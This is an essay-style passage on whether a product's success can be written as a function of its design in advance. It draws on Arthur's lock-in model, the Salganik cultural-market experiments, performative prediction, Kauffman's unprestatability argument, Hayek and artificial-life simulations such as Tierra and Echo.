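A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if 8 + n_A is greater than 10 + n_B, which happens once A is at least three ahead. From then on, every new buyer chooses A and its lead can only grow, which economists call lock-in. B takes the market in the same way if it gets three ahead. Until one of them does, if buyers who find the payoffs equal follow their natural preference, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each new buyer.

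At the start, each technology has an even chance of winning. If the first buyer happens to prefer technology A, its chance rises to two thirds, and if the second does too, to five sixths. The contest lasts nine buyers on average and is over by the twenty-first in 94% of cases. Once it is decided, every later buyer chooses the winner.

An observer who knows both products and everybody's preferences can be certain that one technology will take the whole market, but can't tell which without knowing the order in which adopters arrive. In an earlier version of the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur remarks that someone with infinitely detailed knowledge could presumably work out the result. So in his model the function from circumstances to success exists, but the observer lacks some of its inputs.

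The odds can be calculated, however, and they depend on the design. Suppose engineers improve A before the launch so that it is worth 1 more to every buyer. A now needs a lead of only two to win and B needs a lead of four, so A's chance rises from a half to two thirds. An engineer can write down A's chance of winning as a function of its design in advance and maximise it, although this is little help in predicting the outcome of any single market. The improvement also has to come early. If A is already 50 users behind, B is worth 48 more even to buyers who prefer A, and an improvement of 1 makes no difference.

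The contest takes longer to decide when feedback is weaker. Puffert's *Path Dependence* tabulates a version in which payoffs rise by 1 for every ten users. A technology then needs a lead of more than 20 users to win, and if the payoffs rise smoothly, the contest takes 441 buyers on average to decide. Quality also matters slightly more, since the same improvement now gives A a 74% chance of winning.

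Payoffs can also fall with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. In Arthur's model, when one technology gets too far ahead under these conditions, buyers choose the other, and the market shares approach half each regardless of the order in which buyers arrive. Here too the products change the conditions they compete under, but anyone who knows the payoffs can predict the outcome.

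### Whether the better product wins anyway

Neither technology is better for everyone in this example. In another of Arthur's tables, A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten users, while B's starts at only 4 but rises by 3. Each buyer in turn compares the current payoffs and chooses A. If each payoff applies to ten buyers, a hundred buyers get a total of 1,450 from A, but would have got 1,750 from B.

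The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that anyone who knew this table could make money from it. An owner of B could pay the first ten buyers a little over 6 each and the next ten a little over 3, about 90 in all, and recover the money from later buyers. If nobody knows the table, the market can still settle on A, but Liebowitz and Margolis don't count that as an avoidable error. An error is avoidable only if somebody knows enough to choose correctly but fails to profit from it, while buyers know only their immediate payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis consider these conditions very restrictive and argue that the well-known examples of lock-in to an inferior technology are not valid.

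The home video recorder is one of these examples. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving in 1977. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute this to recording time. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so the new machines could record for four hours when Betamax could record for two. This account conflicts with the usual story, in which VHS was an inferior format that won because it got ahead and stayed ahead.

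The QWERTY keyboard is a more disputed case. Puffert accepts critics' finding that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims for its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, were dubious. The ergonomic studies these critics cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6% at most, while an ergonomics expert Puffert consulted puts it at about 10%.

Puffert, an economic historian, replies that nobody could have known the table in most of the interesting cases. The standard railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, came from the coal tramway where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many railway engineers would now prefer a broader gauge than Stephenson's but don't think it is worth the cost of conversion.

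Puffert's strongest example of waste is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. According to research he cites, larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the mines owned many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both industries. Even this example may not convince Liebowitz and Margolis, because it is unclear whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the ownership rules.

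Much of this dispute is about whether markets choose badly, but a designer needs to know whether anyone can calculate the winner beforehand. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that efficiency can't predict which of several equally good products will win. But their history of the video recorder also counts against Krähenbühl. Recording time is easy to measure before a launch, and the electronics company RCA had publicly called two hours essential before it agreed to sell VHS machines. If success usually follows from features like that, much of the adaptation function can still be written in advance, despite early accidents.

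It is hard to judge from history how often a design changes the conditions it is judged under. Arthur suggests that petrol cars gained their decisive advantage over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. If so, the cars in Krähenbühl's 1898 example are part of the reason later cars burned petrol. But we can't tell how often steam would have won, because we can't rerun the 1890s.

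### The same songs in eight worlds

Researchers can run the same market for songs more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it.

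The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other participants also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, participants who could see the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity harder to ignore.

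A song's success was its share of all downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average difference in share between two songs and runs from 0, when all songs do equally well, to 1. They measured each song's unpredictability as the average difference in its share between every pair of worlds, then averaged the results over all 48 songs. A song with 1%, 4% and 7% of downloads in three worlds would score 4 percentage points. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group into two halves a thousand times and averaged the differences between the halves.

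In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and success was less predictable. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. A reanalysis, *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009), found that in four runs the most downloaded song had between 19 and 39.5 times as many downloads as the least popular song that anyone downloaded.

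Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. This makes their experiment close to a direct test of an adaptation function, because the score depends only on the song and its audience. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, and the ranks of songs in the middle were the hardest to predict. The researchers argue that knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not remove the remaining uncertainty, since the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of people.

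In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the best songs eventually regained their popularity.

Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, repeated the original design with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals in 16 worlds. They again found an unpredictable market dominated by a few winners. They also discuss an experiment by Antenore and colleagues that found no effect of social influence. It used only ten songs, so participants could try them all and did not need other people's opinions.

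That explanation fits another result Epstein and colleagues describe. In the original data, the download counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A researcher can therefore use a small group to measure beforehand how likely listeners are to download a song. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) uses such a measure to show that if a site lists songs by quality instead of popularity, the market becomes predictable and the best songs become the hits, even though people still see the download counts. The list's designer can thus make success easier or harder to predict.

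The success of a song is probably unusually hard to predict. Someone buying a motor can look up its power consumption, and so has less reason to rely on what strangers chose. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which also have advertisements and critics, than in their experiment.

### Adjusting to one's own effects

A firm that doesn't know how its surroundings will respond can release a design, observe the result and optimise again. Machine-learning engineers constantly retrain models in this way, because a model's predictions can change what it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and analyses mathematically what repeated retraining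 does.

They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that the model meets once people act on its predictions. D is the response map, the counterpart of R. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

The model's settings appear twice in the performative risk (PR), because they affect both its predictions and the cases it is judged on. A performatively *optimal* model has the lowest possible PR. It may differ from a performatively *stable* model, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

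Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for subscriptions. Suppose a firm has two equally large groups of customers. Left alone, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would renew. The firm looks after likely renewers and neglects the rest, so actual renewals rise by 2 points for every 10 points its forecast is above 50%, and fall by 2 for every 10 points below. For the first group, a forecast of 70% produces renewals of 74%. The firm retrains and forecasts 74%, which produces 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, and at 25% for the other group. These final forecasts are the stable model, which has an average squared error of 0.1875.

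The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%. Actual renewals are then about 77% and 23%, so the forecasts are wrong, but the average squared error falls to 0.183 because the exaggerated forecasts make customers behave more uniformly, which makes them easier to predict. An optimiser that takes account of its own influence can therefore improve its score by changing customers' behaviour instead of understanding it better.

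Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit;
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the settings change;
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change.

Each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ. In the subscription example this factor is 0.2, so the forecasts settle quickly. The surroundings must respond weakly to the deployed model, relative to how clearly the data identify one best model. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge.

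A process can also settle in the wrong place. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, and retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk. This can happen with a network of charging stations for electric cars. Suppose the profit is zx − x²/2, where x is the size of the network and z is the demand per station. People buy electric cars where they can charge them, so demand grows with the network, say as z = 0.75x.

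The firm starts with a network of size x = 8, sees a demand of 6, and calculates that the best size for that demand is 6. It cuts the network to 6, demand falls to 4.5, and it cuts again. Each decision is correct for the demand just observed, but profit falls from 16 to 9 and then to about 5, and the network shrinks towards nothing. When the effect of network size on demand is included, profit is x²/4, so the firm should have expanded for as long as demand kept pace.

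Much later work has looked for better ways to reach a stable point. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems, and shows in experiments that it can also speed up convergence. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes many other variants, including one meant to protect under-represented groups. None of this would help the charging firm, because it was already converging on a stable point.

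### Building the response into the objective

The firm lacked one number, the 0.75. With it, the firm could have maximised x²/4, an ordinary function of its own design. The same holds for any design whose response map R the designer knows, because A(x, R(x)) can be written out and optimised like any other function. The obstacle to an explicit objective is therefore ignorance of R, not feedback itself. Such an objective is also not circular in the way that Kloumann and Tygert complained of, since a designer can estimate R before the launch and the launch can prove the estimate wrong.

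Perdomo and colleagues assume that the response map is fixed, so releasing the same model at two different times must produce the same data. Many markets would break this assumption. In Arthur's market, for example, the same machine wins half the time if it starts level and never if it starts 50 users behind. A designer there would have to include the current state of the market in the map and accept probabilities instead of a definite outcome.

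Economists face the problem of unknown responses when they predict the effects of government policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the argument now called the Lucas critique, that an equation estimated under one policy need not hold under another because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. His best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Past data suggested that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once firms and workers expect the higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the reduction in unemployment disappears.

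Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what constrains them, and to use that model to predict how they would respond to a new policy. Performative prediction instead assumes that the response is smooth and leaves people's aims out of the model, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out. If the response is smooth, a firm can learn from small changes to what it already sells, but it learns little from them about a radically new product. A model of people's aims can cover the new product if it describes those aims correctly.

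To learn from experience how its designs change the conditions they are judged under, a firm has to separate the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for data streams. Live product tests also help, but a trial of chargers in one town can't show whether car makers will redesign their cars once every town has chargers.

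## Uses and properties that cannot be listed in advance

A firm learns from trials only about the things it chose to measure. The charging company could have estimated how demand grows with its network, because it knew that demand mattered. Trials don't help when success comes to depend on something nobody thought to record. Such a variable is unprestatable, meaning that nobody can name it before it arises.

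Krähenbühl's closest example is the telecommunications market of 1990, which he raises while discussing how far a product can spread. Steady demand for small city cars around Paris limits the combined sales of all models, but the corresponding limit in telecommunications did not hold. People also began replacing their telephones at a rate he finds staggering. He concludes that such limits hold only in the short term, because products multiply and become resources for one another.

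Buyers in 2005 compared telephones by their cameras, their games and the number of text messages included in the monthly price. These are better candidates for unprestatable variables than the number of telephones. Someone writing a fitness function for telephones in 1990 would probably have listed sound quality, reliability and price. But Krähenbühl doesn't examine any forecasts from the time, and a single accurate one would refute his claim that nobody could have imagined the later market.

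Krähenbühl also mentions an opposite theory. In 1981, the writer Jean-Christophe Rufin argued that complex systems can evolve into only a finite number of forms, all foreseeable, much as the periodic table has a place for every element. According to Krähenbühl, no other author took up this theory.

### Physics begins with a complete list

The most detailed argument against such a table comes from biology. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, compare evolution with the way physicists make predictions. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, illustrates the physicists' method with seven balls on a billiard table. Each ball's position and momentum take two numbers each, so 28 numbers describe the whole system. Physicists call the set of all possible combinations of these numbers the phase space, and they know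 it before any ball moves. They then calculate what happens from the laws of motion, the starting positions and the edges of the table.

The calculation may fail in practice, because a tiny error in the starting positions can grow until the forecast is worthless. But the same 28 numbers are always enough to describe the balls. Physicists can also handle systems in which the number of variables changes. Each gas particle that enters or leaves an open container adds or removes six numbers, but the theory already covers particles of that kind.

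The relevant quantities can also be listed in advance when a system has feedback. A river erodes the banks that direct it, which makes its course hard to calculate, but Longo and colleagues see no difficulty in principle because the physicist knows which quantities to put in the equations. Charging networks that create their own demand are like the river in this respect.

Physicists build a phase space from quantities that stay the same while a system changes, such as energy, and these give them their list of variables. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists can't do the same. Selection acts on whole organisms, so the variables that matter in evolution are organs and what they do for the organism, and these change.

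Their main example is the swim bladder. Water got into the lungs of some lungfish, leaving sacs that held both air and water. The swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth, evolved from such sacs. Buoyancy now affected which fish survived, although a description of lungs as breathing organs would not have included it. A worm or a bacterium might then evolve to live only in swim bladders, and features of the bladder that are irrelevant to the fish could decide whether that organism survives.

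Kauffman calls the possibilities one step away from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. Swim bladders entered the adjacent possible once there were lungfish, and the worm's way of life entered it only once there were swim bladders. The bladder makes the worm's evolution possible without causing it, a relation Longo and colleagues call enablement. They argue that nobody could name all the changes of this kind that might happen to humans in the next three million years, because nobody can name every environment humans might face or know when the list is complete.

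To write an equation of motion, you need to know which variables it relates. Evolution keeps adding variables that nobody could have named in advance, so nobody can write an equation for its whole course. Solving such an equation would also require knowing the boundary conditions, the equivalent of the table's edges. In evolution these are the niches that organisms live in, which nobody can state beforehand either. Longo and colleagues apply the same conclusion to economic and cultural evolution, though only in passing.

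The properties of fish can't be listed in advance, even though fish consist of atoms and physicists can state every possible arrangement of atoms. A list of arrangements doesn't identify properties such as buoyancy, or show which arrangements will occur. Longo and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction ever will. With 20 kinds of amino acid, for example, there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins 200 amino acids long, far more than could have formed since the universe began.

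Longo and colleagues argue against laws in the physicist's strict sense. They accept that a bacterium can cause pneumonia, and that biologists can define a space of possibilities locally when it helps them understand something. Most engineering is local in this way. Someone designing next year's brake pads can list what matters with some confidence, even if no one can predict how cars will change in the long run.

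### The uses of a screwdriver

In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) apply the argument to economics. They criticise management researchers who picture firms as climbers on a fitness landscape, an image Kauffman did much to create.

On a fitness landscape, a firm's difficulty is that it could score any one version of its product but has too many versions to score them all. A product with 24 on-off features has about 16.8 million versions, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. Computer scientists call the hardest problems of this type NP-complete. A proposed answer to one can be checked quickly, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

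Felin and colleagues think this misdescribes what entrepreneurs do, because it assumes that somebody has already listed the features. They say the real difficulty is the *frame problem*. In early artificial intelligence research, the term referred to the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. Felin and colleagues use it more broadly, to mean that nobody can list all the possible actions and uses in a situation. A faster computer makes a large search easier, but it can't score a feature that isn't on the list.

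A screwdriver can turn a screw, wedge a door open or open a can of paint. Tied to a stick, it becomes a fishing spear, which the owner can rent to local people for 5% of the catch. Kauffman argues that the number of uses is indefinite and that, unlike whole numbers, they have no natural order. He infers that no algorithm can list them all, or in general find a new one.

His business examples work in the same way. In a story that he admits may not be true, engineers designing a tractor mount a huge engine block on one chassis after another, and each chassis breaks. Then one engineer notices that the block is rigid enough to serve as the chassis. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that a man in a tiny Tokyo flat with 2,000 books and a new baby had scanned his books into his iPad, sold them, and started a business doing the same for other people in return for a share of the sale price. Apple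 surely didn't have this business in mind when it designed the iPad.

An adaptation function for the iPad would have needed a term for how much people in small flats wanted to get rid of their books. One for an engine block would have needed a term for its strength as a frame. If new terms like these keep being needed, no function written at launch will stay complete.

### A list that contains everything

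Kauffman's premises don't establish his conclusion, because a simple program can print every possible description of a use. It prints all the strings of one character, then all those of two, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length, so every use that anyone will ever describe in English is somewhere on the list. This puts the uses in an order, although not a natural one. "Use the engine block as the chassis" has 35 characters, so the program reaches it after roughly 10⁵⁰ other strings.

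Longo and colleagues anticipate part of this objection when they write that new functions may need new names and new meanings. A reader in 1900 would have taken the "web" in "sell it on the web" to mean a spider's web. But the list also contains longer strings that explain the web in the vocabulary of 1900, and a patient reader could have understood them. Felin and colleagues also weaken their own case by conceding that the set of adjacent possibilities is "extremely large, though not infinite", because an algorithm can list any finite set of descriptions.

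The list would be useless to a designer, since almost everything on it is gibberish and most of the rest is false or trivial. But it does show that the designer lacks knowledge of how much a variable will matter, even when someone can already name it. Engineers could measure the stiffness of an engine block long before anyone built a tractor around one, and the specifications for European digital mobile phones already included text messages in the 1980s, but hardly anyone knew how much either would matter.

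In a similar case, some ant species cross gaps by linking their legs to form a bridge of their own bodies. A simulation that treats ants as dots following chemical trails reproduces their paths well, but it will never produce a bridge because the dots have no legs. A programmer who has seen a bridge can add legs to the simulation, but before seeing one had no more reason to include them than to include the ants' eye colour.

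Felin and colleagues also wrote that humans constantly solve the frame problem while computers don't. This claim is much less convincing now that language models can suggest unfamiliar uses for a screwdriver on request. A person or a program can find a new use without having a complete list of uses.

### Knowing every variable but not which will matter

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, separates naming the variables from knowing which will matter, and treats both mathematically. He starts from a system whose detailed states are all known. People usually describe such a system by *coarse-graining*, which means using fewer variables and so counting many detailed states as one. Describing a gas by its temperature, for example, counts all equally hot states as one. Every possible variable corresponds to some way of sorting the detailed states into groups.

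A set of descriptions is *formally prestatable* if a finite procedure can generate a vocabulary that lets people write each description in the set with finitely many terms. The set is *dynamically prestatable* if, in addition, an algorithm can decide whether any given term in the vocabulary will ever become relevant.

Both obstacles disappear when the system is finite, deterministic and fully specified. There are 15 ways to sort four states into groups. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 states, and the number of ways to group them has about 2,000 digits, but a program with enough time could still list them all. Such a system must also eventually return to a state it has already been in and repeat itself from there, so an observer who runs it until then has seen every variable that will ever matter.

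An infinite system has more groupings than any list can hold, so no vocabulary covers them all. Palessandro warns against treating this as very important, because most of the groupings have no apparent physical meaning. His main result concerns a system whose vocabulary is complete.

A simple example has an endless row of numbered cells, each permanently containing a 0 or a 1, and a display that shows one digit. At each step, a controller either copies the digit from one cell to the display or sets the display to 0. Someone predicting the display for the next few steps needs to know a cell's content only if the controller is about to copy it. The vocabulary is the content of cell 1, the content of cell 2, and so on.

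If the controller takes the cells in order, the relevant variables change at every step, but anyone can predict when cell 500 will matter.

Suppose we replace it with a controller that runs computer programs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It runs one step of one program at a time and returns to every program again and again. Program n receives the number n as its input, and when it stops, the controller copies cell n. Cell n therefore matters at some time if and only if program n eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will stop. An algorithm that could tell which cells will ever matter would solve this problem, so no such algorithm exists.

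This system is deterministic, and anyone can calculate its state at any given step. If a cell is going to matter, an observer who waits long enough will see that it does. But no general method can identify all the cells that never will.

### From the row of cells to a market

Palessandro has therefore proved that a complete list of variables and exact knowledge of the rules are not always enough to work out which variables will matter. The result has less bearing on telephones, because it requires an endless row of cells and concerns whether a cell will *ever* matter, whereas a telephone company cares about a limited period, such as the next fifteen years. For any fixed number of steps, one can compute the answer by running the controller that far. The proof also rules out only a method that works for every cell. Many individual cells are easy to decide, such as one whose program obviously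 stops at once. Nobody has shown that markets select relevant properties in the way this controller selects cells.

In another respect, the telephone company is worse off than the person watching the display, who knows the controller's rules. Palessandro adds that a finite system can be unprestatable in practice, when an exhaustive search would need more time, memory or energy than anyone has. This weaker obstacle is plausibly the one that applies to markets. Unlike the halting problem, it allows good guesses, so a shortlist of properties that will probably matter is useful even if it misses some.

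*Economics for a creative world* (Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues, 2014) answers four economists who had commented on a companion paper. One of them, Pavel Pelikan, had objected that causes could work by probability instead of certainty. Koppl and colleagues reply that people can assign probabilities only to outcomes they can state, unless they describe the outcomes in very general terms.

That exception is more useful to designers than the paper suggests. A car maker can't estimate the probability of a regulation nobody has conceived, but it can look up how often new regulations have forced it to redesign an engine, and then leave some spare room under the bonnet.

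John Foster thought the paper too quick to dismiss mathematics. The reply was that, strictly speaking, the paper's argument applies only to models that need a stable space of possibilities. Design optimisation uses such a model, because the engineer fixes the parameters and the objective before the search begins.

David Colander wanted economists to work like engineers and look for the strategy that brings about the best change in a poorly understood situation. Koppl and colleagues object that "best" requires a ranking with a top, and therefore a given set of things to rank. They regard a kangaroo's front legs as the outcome of the path evolution happened to take, not as optimal. They say they disagree among themselves about what to do instead. Longo, for instance, favours a more urgent collective response to dangers such as new chemicals that may disrupt hormones.

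The objection applies to claims about the best possible design. But an engineer can test two finished pumps to find out which is better for a given job without knowing every pump that could be built.

### Knowledge in ten thousand places

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason why no planner can write such a function, and it applies even when every variable has a name. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on exists but is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty.

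Suppose a firm is designing a pump for 10,000 farms. A farmer will buy it if it can lift water from the farm's well and costs no more than it is worth to that farmer. Sales are then

the number of farms i for which dᵢ ≤ D and vᵢ ≥ p,

where D is the depth the pump can handle, p is its price, dᵢ is the depth of the well and vᵢ is what the pump is worth to the farmer. The firm has named every variable and, by assumption, the formula is correct. But it contains 20,000 numbers that are spread over 10,000 farms.

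A survey could collect the depths. The pump's value to a farmer is harder to find out, because it depends on what else the farmer could do, such as borrow a neighbour's pump or plant a crop that needs less water. Many farmers will never have had a reason to work it out.

Hayek thought that prices make up for much of this. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. An engineer who puts the price of copper into a cost function also draws on the knowledge of miners and buyers on other continents, so an objective function can contain a good deal of knowledge that the engineer doesn't have. But a market price describes things people already trade, under present conditions. The architects of the school in Lyon had the correct price of heating oil for 1969, but they couldn't get a market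 price for a pump that nobody had yet offered for sale.

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek argued that competition also brings out facts that nobody would otherwise know or use, including which things people value enough to count as goods. He pointed out that nobody would hold a race if they knew beforehand who would win. A foundry might honestly quote its lowest price for the pump's housing, then find a cheaper way to cast it after a rival quotes less. An earlier survey couldn't have collected the foundry's new price, because nobody knew it yet.

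The foundry's cost is still an ordinary variable, which separates Hayek's point from Kauffman's. Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023), in *Creative evolution in economics*, also describe knowledge as local, but they mean that a listener may have to revise their picture of the world before they can understand it, not that its owner can't put it into words or that nobody could extract it. For example, a blacksmith who sees that a broken screwdriver could be used as a horseshoe nail can tell the toolmaker, but the toolmaker's sales forecast has no category for that use.

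Hayek accepted that where competition is valuable because nobody knows the facts, nobody can check how many of the discoverable facts it has found. Competition also tests only the products that firms put on sale. If every pump maker assumes that farmers won't pay for a deeper pump, none of them will build one, and the sales figures will never show that they were wrong.

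## What artificial-life simulations show about laws of behaviour

In a computer simulation, researchers can launch products that no real firm would risk making, and they know all the rules because a programmer wrote them. Krähenbühl therefore takes his evidence from artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer programs and other artificial systems. He says that researchers in this field generally fail to find laws of behaviour.

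He allows that such worlds have regularities, but objects that researchers must look for them with methods closer to sociology than to mathematical deduction, even when the rules are few and simple. Researchers have to watch what happens and look for patterns because they can't work out the result from the rules.

An engineer would want one particular kind of law. Krähenbühl defines adaptation by how well a species survives from one generation to the next, given its numbers. In a simulated world of programs that copy themselves, the law would therefore give

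w(x, n) = the average number of copies that a program of type x leaves in its lifetime,

where n lists how many programs of each type are present. A type spreads if w is above 1 and dwindles if w is below 1. Anyone can estimate w by running the simulation many times from the same population and counting the copies. A law would be a formula that gives the answer with much less work, ideally even for types that haven't appeared yet.

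### Programs that use their neighbours

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known world of this kind. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer whose memory usually holds 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. The programming language has only 32 instructions, and he designed it so that a program would often still work after a random change.

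Tierra runs every program for a short time in turn and does not score any of them. Occasional errors change an instruction or make it misfire. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, mostly the oldest first, although programs that cause errors go sooner.

Two details of the design mattered a great deal. A program can't overwrite its neighbours, but it can run their code. A jump instruction gives a short pattern instead of an address, and the computer searches outwards in both directions for the nearest matching pattern and continues from there. A program that has lost its own copying routine can therefore still reproduce if its jump leads to a neighbour's routine. Ray called such programs parasites.

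Later in the runs, some hosts were immune to parasites, and "hyper-parasites" exploited the parasites. Some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded those groups. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the largest program had over 23,000 instructions, while the smallest had 22 and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. A prediction that shorter programs would do better would have been partly right, but the ancestor's 80 instructions were only 3.6 times as many, so the small program must also have had a quicker method of copying.

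A parasite's w is zero when there are no hosts, and it falls when the hosts are immune. Immunity had no value before there were parasites, so someone writing a formula for w based on the ancestor and its close relatives would have had no reason to include it. Ray had hoped for this, and wrote that freely evolving creatures would discover "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". He told the *Messenger* that he had no idea Tierra would produce all these types.

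Taylor argues in *Creativity in Evolution* that specific features of Tierra, and the way Ray had written the ancestor program, made parasites very easy to evolve. If so, a careful reader of the jump rule might have predicted them. Ray's surprise shows that the designer of a simple world can miss an important consequence of its rules, but not that nobody could have derived it.

### Trading letters in Echo

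Krähenbühl refers readers to a 1995 book by John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms. Holland created a simulated world, Echo, to help develop a general theory of ecosystems, economies and other complex adaptive systems. In *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, Smith and Bedau (2000) tested whether Echo behaves like such a system.

The agents in Echo live on a grid and collect resources, which the program represents by letters such as a, b, c and d. An agent's genome consists of the same letters, so the agent can reproduce only when it has collected enough of them to copy its genome. The genome includes tags, which other agents can detect, and conditions, which they can't. An agent may attack another if its combat condition matches the beginning of the other's tag, as "ab" matches "abb". Trading and mating work similarly but need a match in both directions. In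 a trade, each agent hands over its surplus of one particular letter. In the version that Bertelle describes in *Evolution et adaptation*, the winner of a fight takes everything the loser had, including the letters of its genome.

Holland illustrated these rules with flies that attack caterpillars, and ants that attack the flies and trade with the caterpillars. A caterpillar's success therefore depends on how many ants are nearby, even though the ants interact with it directly only by trading.

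Smith and Bedau ran thousands of simulations, many of them a million generations long. They chose runs of 100,000 generations that differed only in the mutation rate for close study, and listed the genomes that lasted a long time or had many copies. In most cases, the most significant feature of a genome was how many times it contained the letter its owner gave away in trades. For example, one genome that appeared in generation 13,476 and lasted until about generation 34,000 contained its traded letter six times.

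This is a regularity about which designs last, and anyone can read the relevant number off the design. Smith and Bedau found it by the "sociological" method that Krähenbühl describes, but it would still be useful to an engineer designing agents for Echo. It isn't a formula for w, which would also have to take into account the other agents present.

They also concluded that Echo lacks the variety of groups within groups that complex adaptive systems have, such as cells that form bodies. This makes Echo a poor model of an economy, where people form firms and firms form industries. This limitation doesn't undermine Krähenbühl's reasoning, because he needs Echo only as an easy case. Researchers did find a useful pattern in Echo, however, which is a bigger difficulty for him.

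### Whether anything new keeps happening

Avida, a later world inspired by Tierra, shows that implicit selection and a written score can coexist. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) describes self-copying programs that interact only locally on a two-dimensional grid and are bred to perform simple computations. Programs still have to copy themselves to survive, but the experimenter also rewards chosen abilities, so part of w is known in advance. Adami and Brown could then examine how the programs' ability to adapt depended on mutation rate and population size.

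Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard looked for regularities of a different kind. They wanted to compare artificial worlds with one another and with the fossil record, so they measured whether successful new types keep appearing, without asking which types succeed. Diversity is the number of types present. Cumulative activity measures how much success the existing types have accumulated over time, and the statistic is its average per type. New activity is the number of new types that pass a chosen threshold of success, divided by diversity. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* sets out the four classes that Bedau distinguishes:

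| Class | Diversity | Average cumulative activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive evolution | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Unbounded but uncreative | bounded | unbounded | none |
| 3. Creative but bounded | bounded | bounded | positive |
| 4. Creative and unbounded | unbounded | positive | positive |

In the second class, old types keep accumulating success and nothing replaces them. Bedau applied the statistics to several artificial worlds, including Echo and Tierra, and none reached the fourth class, though the fossil record shows unbounded growth in adaptive activity.

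A designer can't use these statistics to choose which program to write, but they do limit what artificial life can prove about markets. The claim that success comes to depend on things nobody could have named is about endless novelty. These simulations didn't produce endless novelty, so evidence for the claim has to come from organisms and economies.

### Warriors written by a language model

Recent work lets researchers study thousands of competing programs at once. Core War, a game from 1984, puts programs called warriors into a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells, and the last program running wins. A warrior can place an instruction in an opponent's path that stops the opponent when executed. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write new warriors and modify existing ones.

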